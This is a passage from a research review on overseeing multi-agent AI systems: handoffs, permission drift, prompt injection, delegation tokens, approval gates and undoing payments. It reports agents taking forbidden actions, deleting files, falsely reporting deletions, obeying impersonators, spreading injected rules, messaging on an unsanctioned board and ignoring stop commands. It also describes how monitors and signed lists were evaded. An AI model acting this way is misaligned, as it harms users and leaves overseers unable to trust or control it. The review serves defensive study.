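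A handoff can also mention a limit but word it so weakly that the next agent doesn't follow it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, built synthetic office tasks in which a reviewing agent correctly noticed that a required approval was missing. A separate model call then wrote the handoff to an executing agent, which chose what to do without seeing the full policy. In one task, a summary for a vendor needed a security review before anyone sent it, but the handoff described the review as a formality to complete later. The executing agent acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

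When the handoff left the next agent to resolve the missing approval, 76.7% of the requirements were no longer binding, and the executing agent chose a forbidden action 60.8% of the time. When the researchers passed on the original requirement unchanged, neither happened in any run.

The figures for forbidden actions partly reflect the set-up, because the researchers told the executing agent to rely on the handoff and not to stop merely because of a caveat. On one fixed set of handoffs, a prompt to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But the prompt did not repair the handoffs, so another agent that received them without it could still take forbidden actions. Restoring the full requirement cut forbidden actions to zero.

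In a related test, an explicit stop label prevented every forbidden action, but naming the missing approval without the label left the rate of forbidden actions at 73.4%. For the refunds, "Do not pay before Friday" would probably work much better than "Finance has mentioned a hold".

### How permissions widen

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep to what a user has authorised when nobody is trying to attack or mislead them. Each of its 600 tasks combines work the agents should do with actions the user has reserved. In one, the agents must check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch. They have the tool that issues payments, but may not issue any until the user approves.

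Single agents took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. In hierarchies of supervisors and workers, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1%, but they completed only 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the hierarchies. The deeper hierarchies also contained more agents and more handoffs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether depth alone caused the increase.

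A team with a strong lead agent and weaker workers took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team that used the strong model throughout. A company that tests each vendor's agent separately could miss this.

In these experiments, an instruction widens as agents reword it and pass it along, so that "prepare the payments" becomes "process the payments". The agent's credentials then determine how much damage the misunderstanding can do. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and traced it to an agent with access to the entire file system, which the request had not authorised.

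An obvious safeguard is for one of the agents to object. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. They argue that current models comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through a long chain of agents unchallenged. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to verify them, especially when the result is hard to undo. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test how often such an agent would interrupt people unnecessarily.

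### False reports and misplaced obedience in *Agents of Chaos*

An orchestrator also has to decide whether to believe the reports it gets back. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), a study of agents that shared chat servers with people, describes some of the best-documented false reports.

The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, on two servers on the chat service Discord. The agents had email, persistent memory and their own virtual machines, where they could run any command. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to break them.

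The paper describes eleven main case studies and five further attempts that the agents withstood. The main cases include leaks of private data, destructive commands, endless loops, impersonation, and an agent that made larger and larger concessions to a researcher who made it apologise. Two of the eleven are different. One is about a model provider whose service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects, and the other mostly describes two agents successfully helping each other download a research paper.

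A researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and then wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for that, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. The researcher agreed, and agreed again when Ash double-checked. Ash then wiped its local email set-up and falsely claimed that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the message on the provider's website. Ash had asked the researcher to confirm the reset but hadn't asked the owner, whose email it was.

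When an agent reports "secret deleted", a person can open the mailbox to check, but another agent may plan its next step around the report without verifying it. Li and Wang recommend that the software environment record which agent called which tool, so that nobody has to rely on the agents' own accounts.

#### Obeying people who weren't the owner

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them and gave no clear reason. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that were unrelated to that researcher. The agent Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but handed over the full email that contained it.

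In the most serious case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner. In the shared channel, Ash noticed that the account was not its owner's and refused. In a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier exchange, it accepted the name and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents have no reliable model of whom they serve and tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively. In the refunds channel, Ben's request was more recent and more urgent than Ana's hold.

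Contact between agents sometimes helped. After Mira moved a file that Doug had refused to move, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same thing on both of them, and they agreed on a stricter policy. In another case, both agents rejected an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's Discord account. They were right, but they had checked by messaging that same account, and their agreement made the check look stronger than it was. When the researchers told two agents to keep answering each other, the agents did so for at least nine days.

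#### What case studies can establish

*Agents of Chaos* shows that these failures can happen, but it doesn't estimate how often. The participants were looking for failures, and the paper doesn't document every attempt that didn't produce one. One of the eleven cases took place after the two weeks ended. The software was also an early prototype in which scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents had far more access to their machines than most office work requires.

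The distinction between owners and non-owners also works badly in a shared channel, because an agent there is supposed to take requests from people who don't own it, like Ben.

### Prompt injection in a shared channel

The people who misled Ash addressed it directly, but prompt injection only requires an agent to read text that contains instructions, such as the customer complaint with instructions to issue extra refunds.

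This is possible because a language model receives its standing instructions, the thread, an attached document and another agent's report as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. Despite the role labels, the model has no separate mechanism for commands, so a sentence in a document can work like an instruction no matter who wrote it. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug.

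Models can still become better at resisting it. One agent in their study refused more than 14 variations of an attempt to claim special privileges. That is encouraging, but another wording might still work.

In a shared channel, more people and programs can add text that the agent reads. Members paste emails from customers, connected apps post updates, and other agents add summaries. A summary can hide where an instruction came from. If a customer's complaint demands refunds for three more orders and a subagent reports that "three further orders need refunding", the orchestrator receives the customer's demand as if it were the subagent's own finding.

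Instructions can also spread between agents. In one of the case studies, Ash adopted a set of rules that a non-owner could still edit. It later followed harmful rules that this person added, tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server. It also shared the rules with another agent without anyone telling it to. Agents may also communicate outside the channels their operators intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents under test that had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

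Some designs therefore stop the model from deciding what untrusted text may do. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, CaMeL, which keeps the sequence of actions separate from untrusted data and uses ordinary code to enforce what each action may do. Under such a design, a complaint could supply the order number for a refund that Ana had requested, but it couldn't add another refund.

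### Carrying names and limits through the chain

Software can carry the requester's name and limits separately from a written brief, which can lose them. OAuth has an extension for this called token exchange. An agent presents the user's token and receives a new one that names both the user and the agent acting for her. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a design in which each further agent adds another level to the token. The token could then show the payment system that the payment agent was acting for the first agent, which was acting for Ben.

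As *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, recording the chain doesn't reduce anyone's authority. For that, each agent must be unable to pass on more than it received. If $S_0$ is the set of actions the requester has allowed and $S_i$ is the set that the $i$-th agent in the chain may carry out, the rule for a chain of $k$ agents is

$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq S_2 \supseteq \dots \supseteq S_k$$

which means that each set contains the next. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this scope attenuation.

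A signed delegation token puts the rule into a form that software can check. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), the token for each handoff contains the sender, recipient, permitted actions, purpose, applicable policies, expiry time and a signature. The first sender must be a person. Each token also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the previous token's contents. If someone alters an earlier token, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next token.

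The first token might allow one refund for each of 340 listed orders until the end of the day. The payment agent could give another agent permission to refund 100 of those orders, but it couldn't add a 341st order.

#### What a signature leaves open

A signature can show that nobody has changed a list of requirements since an agent wrote it, but not that the agent listed the right ones. Chen and colleagues tested signed lists in a system where an orchestrator extracted the requirements from a user's request. Ordinary code signed the list and later checked the final decision against it. Under attack, with the small model Qwen3-8B, signed lists reduced the share of decisions that broke a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0%.

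The researchers then added one malicious line before the signing. Bad decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another small model, gemma-4-12b. In each of these bad decisions, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. An extra check before signing blocked all the attacks, but the researchers had designed it using the wording of those same attacks. It also refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

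Xu and colleagues compared two other defences. One checked every pending action against the user's original request, and the other passed a steadily narrowing policy from agent to agent. Checking the original request reduced unauthorised actions for every model configuration and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The narrowing policy blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the agents needed to make and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 points.

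This is a good argument for checking work against the original request, at least when a single request contains all the limits. Ben's request doesn't mention a hold, so checking the refunds against it would only confirm that he wanted them paid. In a channel, the software would also have to check Ana's messages or a list of active holds.

#### How widely companies use them

There seems to be no published count of companies that use signed delegation chains, but the available evidence suggests that few do. Token exchange is an established standard, but tokens whose permissions narrow at every handoff appear mostly in research proposals. Tomašev and colleagues proposed one kind in February, but according to *AIP* (2026), which offers its own protocol, they published no protocol or implementation. *AI Identity* reported in April that NIST's project on agent identity and industry guidance both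 identified the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption.

Some protocols support signatures for part of an exchange. Chen and colleagues note that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, allows a signature on the "card" that describes an agent but defines no equivalent protection for the messages agents send. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, uses signed payment authorisations.

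### How the refunds went out twice

The duplicate refunds in the example channel didn't require an attack or a missing permission. They happened as follows:

1. The first agent sends the payment agent a list of 340 refunds and waits for a report.
2. The payment agent submits the refunds, and the payment system pays all of them.
3. The payment agent reaches its time limit before it can report back.
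4. The first agent can't tell whether the payments failed or only the report did. It sends the task again.
5. The payment agent starts a new conversation and has no memory of the first. It submits the 340 refunds again, and the payment system treats them as new orders and pays them.
6. The payment agent reports that it has paid 340 refunds, and the first agent posts this in the thread.

The report is correct about the second attempt, and everyone expects 340 payments. Someone would have to look in the payment system to find that there were 680.

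Retrying a refund after a timeout is sensible, because otherwise a lost connection could leave customers without their money. To make retries safe, each refund needs a unique request number, called an idempotency key. The payment system stores the number with the result. If the same number arrives again, the system returns the stored result instead of paying again.

The software has to create these numbers before the first attempt and reuse them in the second. If the payment agent makes up new ones each time, the payment system can't recognise the repeats. Ordinary code should attach the numbers to the orders. If they exist only in the written brief, a model might leave them out, as the orchestrator in *AppSci-Bench* left out the field name.

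Each refund also needs its own number. Suppose the payment agent had timed out after 200 payments. Separate numbers would let a second attempt pay only the remaining 140 customers. If the whole list shared one number, the payment system might treat the second attempt as a duplicate and leave those customers unpaid.

Random numbers would let the software catch the first agent's second attempt, but not a colleague's request for the same refunds an hour later, which it would treat as new. Dev could instead base each number on the order and the billing fault, so that the same refund always gets the same number. That works as long as no customer is owed two refunds for the same fault on one order.

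A signed delegation token wouldn't necessarily have prevented the second payment, because Ben's permission would have covered the same 340 orders both times. Limiting refunds to the amount charged would have helped only if the payment system counted earlier refunds for the same order. Request numbers would have limited each customer to one refund, but that refund would still have gone out during Ana's hold.

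## Approving, interrupting and reversing agent actions

Chloe was the last person who could have stopped the refunds from going out during Ana's hold, and she had only a short summary to work from.

A team can control an agent's action before it happens, while it is under way or afterwards, but the longer the team waits, the less it can change. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared early posts in two Reddit communities about agents. In the community for people who deploy agents, control similarly meant who can run what, within which limits, and how to reverse it.

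### Which actions need a gate

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate as three checks in a fixed order. The first blocks actions the agent must never take, the second lets low-risk actions through, and the third sends everything else to a person. To write the rules for the first two, a team has to judge whether it could undo each kind of action and how much damage a mistake would do.

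*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into three groups: those that leave the outside world unchanged, such as a search, those with an inverse that restores the earlier state, and those with no inverse or only a prohibitively expensive one. Disclosure fits this scheme badly because reading the payment records changes nothing, but once the agent posts them in the thread, no command can undo what the four uncleared members have learned.

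The damage an agent's action can do depends on how widely it has effects and how much it costs. An approval rule based only on the tool's name will treat a single $40 refund and a batch of 340 refunds alike, because both use the same payment tool. A limit per refund doesn't solve this, because the agent could make 340 small payments that each fall below it. The rule has to count the total refunded over a day or a task.

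Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the default rules for one of the automated checks in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can freely read files and edit those inside its project. The rules block it from destroying data or sending data outside, weakening security, relying on things it has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. In one incident behind these rules, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

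Someone also has to work out what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool carry a label such as "read-only" or "destructive". But *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the protocol's specification treats these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

A language model can sort tools by the kind of action they perform, though it makes some errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 classify tools from their descriptions and then simulated a ban on each category of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Yan doesn't consider the classification reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

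### Who should approve

An approver needs to understand the action and have the authority to refuse it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the approver shouldn't benefit from approving it. Ben has customers waiting for their money, so he would be a poor judge of his own request. Ana has an interest too, since she wants her hold to stand, but lifting it is her decision.

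Sending a request to several people looks safer than sending it to one. It may not be, if each of them checks less because the others are there. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one designated approver properly checks half of all requests, and that a proper check always finds the problem. She catches 50% of the bad ones. Now suppose three approvers each check a fifth, relying on the other two for the rest. If $q$ is the share that each person checks and $n$ is the number of people, the chance that at least one of them checks a given request is

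$$1 - (1 - q)^n = 1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

The three together catch 48.8%, slightly less than the one. They also carry out more checks, an average of 0.6 per request compared with her 0.5.

The single approver's advantage is small. If each of the three checked 21% of requests, they would do better. But the formula holds only if they choose what to check independently, and people tend to skip the same routine-looking requests. The calculation also leaves out Ana's holidays. A designated approver needs a deputy, and everyone has to know which of them is on duty.

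### What an approver needs to see

An action can look harmless when an agent requests approval because the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note planted in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows that tool and that recipient, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice rows.

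The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 volunteers for each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requested actions would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
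| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Linking the facts seems to help further, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis. Half of the requests these volunteers saw were malicious. A real approver sees a smaller share, so she has less reason to stay alert.

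In this design, the approval request quotes the user's original restriction. It shows the exact tool, item and recipient as recorded by ordinary software, because the agent's own account may be wrong. It also states in one sentence the combined effect of the requested action and the earlier steps, links that sentence to the evidence, and marks any missing evidence as missing.

Reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that ran through several intermediate steps, whether they used the linked view or the log. In a separate test, the software that traces the steps missed or couldn't resolve 13 of 120 violations, and a reviewer is unlikely to spot a consequence that the screen leaves out.

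### What Chloe approved

Suppose Chloe's summary read, "Issue refunds to customers affected by the billing fault." That would be true, but it would leave out how many customers there are, what the refunds cost, who asked for them, and Ana's hold.

A better request, with $40 per customer as an invented amount, would contain:

- Ben's message and Ana's message in their own words, with the time of each;
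- the exact action, which is 340 refunds of $40, or $13,600 in total, with the list of orders attached;
- the consequence, in a sentence such as "This would pay 340 customers while a refund hold is in force, and the company may be unable to recover the money";
- the number of these orders that the payment system already shows as refunded, and any check that the software couldn't complete.

Chloe wouldn't need to know anything about finance to see that the decision belongs to Ana. The request should therefore have a third button that forwards it to Ana. Hossain and colleagues' first principle would show Chloe only Ben's words, so in a channel the request has to quote Ana's as well.

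Even this request couldn't have warned Chloe about the duplicate payment, because no payment had gone out when she read it. The payment agent used her one approval for two attempts. Hossain and colleagues want the software to check again if an action's details change after review, but the second batch was identical to the first, so this check wouldn't have caught it. An approval also needs to expire after one use. The retry would then have come back to Chloe with a note that all 340 orders already had a refund, and she could have stopped it even without request numbers.

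### How many bad actions reviewers catch

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's engineering post reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show that people have stopped reading the prompts, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They may only have preferred another approach, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a single plan than with a command late in a long series.

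Anthropic commissioned a direct test of people's attention to permission prompts, with 1,053 paid testers in a purpose-built coding environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were paid to work on someone else's code and had little to lose, so people guarding their own systems may refuse more often. Having little to lose does less to explain why the refusal rate fell within a session.

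Anthropic says these prompts ask developers for "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At two minutes each, 200 prompts would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. Reviewers can be faster. At the 33 seconds they took with Hossain and colleagues' linked view, 200 prompts would take under two hours, but those reviewers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and contrasts a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. Its results come from modelling, not from experiments with people.

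Yan's preregistered study took 113 people from outside the software industry through a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved every action individually blocked 60% of these seven. In another group, a model screened the actions first and flagged all seven, but people blocked only 54% of them.

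A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only 40%. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions at the last moment. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. All three groups nevertheless reported feeling in control.

These percentages don't measure only errors. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of those who judged every action allowed it, perhaps because they wanted the help. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison with that group less reliable.

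In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents in public projects during 2025. Between the earliest tenth of these reviews and the latest tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people declined over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and if the agents improved, it would be reasonable to approve more and comment less.

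Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve some of its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Among developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The data are self-reported and come from a volunteer sample, and the survey can't establish cause.

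Many people turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not how it would affect the files.

#### From approving to interrupting

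Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions less often and interrupt more often than new users. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That share is over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same Anthropic study. The share of turns that people interrupted rose with experience from 5% to about 9%.

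Some of this may have nothing to do with trust. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as copied by The Greek Courier, that the default setting asked about every action, and people may just have adjusted it to suit their preferences.

Almost all these usage figures describe a single developer watching a single agent write code, where version control can restore an earlier file. A developer who switches from approving each action to interrupting when needed is still watching the agent. In the refunds channel, there may be nobody watching, and there is no version control to restore the earlier state after a payment.

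### Automated reviewers

If people stop reading the prompts, a model can read them instead. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give this reason for the automated reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Anthropic has described how it works:

1. A fixed list lets harmless actions through, along with file edits inside the project.
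2. For everything else, a separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't get the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.
3. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case again.
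4. A blocked agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to turn to a person.

In the trial with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The human testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so having a bored person review this sort of command after auto mode would add very little protection.

However, the commands in that trial were plainly dangerous. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history.

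In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 253 actions, deliberately making the limits of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. More than a third of the actions were file edits within the project, which the reviewing model never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their workload differs from Anthropic's and the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Anthropic has strengthened the system since they published the paper in April.

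Together, the three tests suggest that an automated reviewer is good at recognising a dangerous action but much worse at judging whether somebody permitted it. The question with the refunds is whether somebody permitted them. Ben explicitly asked for them. If the agent had fetched Ana's message with a tool, a reviewer built like Anthropic's wouldn't receive it, because the design removes tool results.

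Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions and reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more code changes. It also reported that no planted instruction had succeeded against its current models in auto mode, but the developer Simon Willison wanted more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. It still tells people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

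### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

The trial showed people becoming less careful over a single session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi fear a more lasting effect. In an August position paper, the three researchers, two at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper contains no new experiment, so its case depends on how sound each step of the reasoning is.

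They argue that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it works, because testing can't cover every sequence of steps beforehand and checking the final output misses errors. This is reasonable, and Ash's false report about the deleted email supports it, but it doesn't follow that a person must do all the judging.

People who approve, interrupt or reverse an agent's actions need to pay sustained attention, know accurately what the agent is doing, and understand the task.

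Then they argue that today's agents make these things hard to maintain. Agents produce more material than anyone can read, and they ask for approvals from people who are also trying to do their own work. The evidence for this is fairly strong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Researchers have also measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

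The argument depends on the claim that prolonged use erodes the abilities themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and weaker critical thinking among people who rely on automation, and what they call initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Applying these findings to people who supervise agents is an inference. Loss of skill is also different from tiredness, since a night's rest won't help an approver who has forgotten how refunds work. Anthropic's trial measured a decline within one session, and Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether reviewing had become worse or the code had become better. To find out whether supervising agents erodes skill, researchers would need to test the same people, when rested, on planted errors at the start of a job and again after months of supervision.

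Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it. If developers train models using approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, models will learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The mechanism is plausible, and similar training already produces models that flatter their users.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that as an automated system improves, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare cases that require intervention. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than less experienced ones, which is weak evidence against this pattern, but it doesn't establish that they interrupt at the right moments.

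Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views:

- **People will adapt**, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent acts and asks her to authorise it, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first half of the reply is the stronger. Fast change makes adaptation harder, but it might also bring agents that need less supervision.
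- **Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but point out that a person still needs attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that no interface can fix an overloaded schedule.
- **Better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that some failures come from people wanting incompatible things. Ana and Ben are a case in point, since a perfectly obedient agent would still have to disobey one of them.

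Their remedies include breaks, shifts, and reviewing related actions as a batch. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. In the refunds channel, Dev could occasionally send Chloe a request to refund more than a customer had paid, with the payment disabled. The company could then measure how often its own reviewers catch errors, which it can't learn from the number of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may use it to judge performance.

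### Granting autonomy in stages

A team can choose a level of oversight between approving everything and approving nothing. Wu and colleagues cite a scale by Feng and colleagues in which the user's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as the agent gains independence. Pilot participants found these levels slow and difficult to interpret, so the survey used a simpler scale from close supervision to independent work.

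Stages of autonomy are easier to understand when they describe a particular job. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes one stage as a limited task with a clear goal, constraints and a definition of done, with a person close enough to interrupt. For refunds, the agent might first prepare a list that Ben submits himself. Later it could submit single refunds after Ana approves them. After that it might pay refunds under $50 on its own, up to a daily total, and Ana would review them together each evening.

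Deciding when to move an agent up a stage is difficult. A long run of approvals is weak evidence that it is ready, because people approve so readily. The number of wrong refunds that customers or auditors later found is much better evidence, though it takes longer to collect. When the agent gets a new model, the team should also move it back a stage until they have checked the new version, since updates can change how an agent handles conflicting instructions.

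In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work explained 2.1%. This may be harmless for a personal tool, but a shared agent's settings could depend mostly on Dev's temperament, and the other 11 members would have to work with them.

### Stopping work in progress

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. People mostly interrupt to correct the work, so a progress display needs to show how the agent has understood the task. For example, it could say "120 of 340 refunds paid, requested by Ben" instead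 of "Issuing refunds" with a spinning icon.

A display is no use if the work finishes before anyone can read it, and software can submit 340 refunds in seconds. Dev could have had the agent pay five customers, post the result and wait ten minutes before continuing. The delay would hardly matter for a refund, and it would have given Ana a chance to object.

A control that cuts off an agent's tool calls from outside the model is more reliable than a message telling the agent to stop, because the model has to interpret the message and may not follow it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A stop control must also reach any agents further down the chain, because halting the first agent in the refunds channel wouldn't halt the payment agent.

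Claude Tag lets anyone in a channel stop a task. This is sensible because the person who notices a problem may not be the one who asked for the work, and stopping usually does little harm. If a job is unsafe to leave half finished, such as moving records between systems, the stop should take effect at the next safe point. Letting anyone stop a task also means that a colleague may stop work she has misunderstood.

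A reasonable rule is that anyone can pause a task, but only the person in charge of the subject can restart it. The agent should report what it has already done, so that people know, for example, whether it has paid 120 customers or 200. Long tasks still need one named person to watch them.

### Undoing and compensating

*Revisable by Design* separates the agent's context, meaning the information it has gathered, from its changes to the outside world. If the agent has issued a refund, rolling back its context doesn't return the money. It is also easy to overlook the context after reversing the refund itself. If Ana recovers the payment but the agent's notes still list it as refunded, the agent will later tell the customer that it was refunded.

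According to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible in classical planning theory if further actions can restore the initial state. Few payments meet that standard. Taking back a refund leaves two entries on the customer's statement, and the customer may have spent the money in between. Most payments can only be compensated for, by an action that makes up for the effect without erasing it.

Software engineers use the saga pattern to recover when a long job fails partway through. They divide the job into small steps and pair each with an action that compensates for it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to agents. For every tool call, the software has to find the compensating action and the information it needs, such as the number of the original payment for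 a refund. It is much easier to save that number when the payment is made than to look for it afterwards.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a team decides in advance whether it can compensate for each action fully, partly or not at all. If it can't compensate for an action at all, the agent needs explicit authorisation before taking it. The double refund can probably be compensated for only partly. The company can write to the 340 customers and ask each for $40 back, or deduct it from their next bill with their agreement, but some will have closed their accounts and some won't answer.

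Compensating actions need separate approval. An agent that tries to correct a mistake by charging 340 cards without permission may cause a worse problem than the first. Other people may also be repairing the same damage, so the agent has to check each order immediately before acting. If Ben has already arranged repayment with 20 customers by phone, an agent working from the original list will ask them again.

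These methods aren't yet common in agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If Ben's list turned out to contain 12 wrong orders, the company could find those 12 payments without searching everything the agent had done that month.

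### Revoking access and ending scheduled tasks

After a serious mistake, people often react first by removing the agent's access. This prevents new actions but may leave earlier ones pending. The payment system may still hold orders it accepted before Dev revoked the credentials, and the payment agent has a separate account that he must also disable. Claude Tag's routines and notes remain after the removal, so a routine could start again if he later restores the connection. Dev needs to pause both agents, revoke both accounts, cancel queued payments and scheduled tasks, and correct the notes before he turns anything back on.

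Scheduled tasks can also cause trouble when no one has made a mistake. A task that runs under a service account keeps running after the person who requested it leaves the company, because nothing in the software changes when her authority ends. *Always-On Agents* found no work that tested whether a system could reverse its effects outside the system once the authority for them had lapsed.

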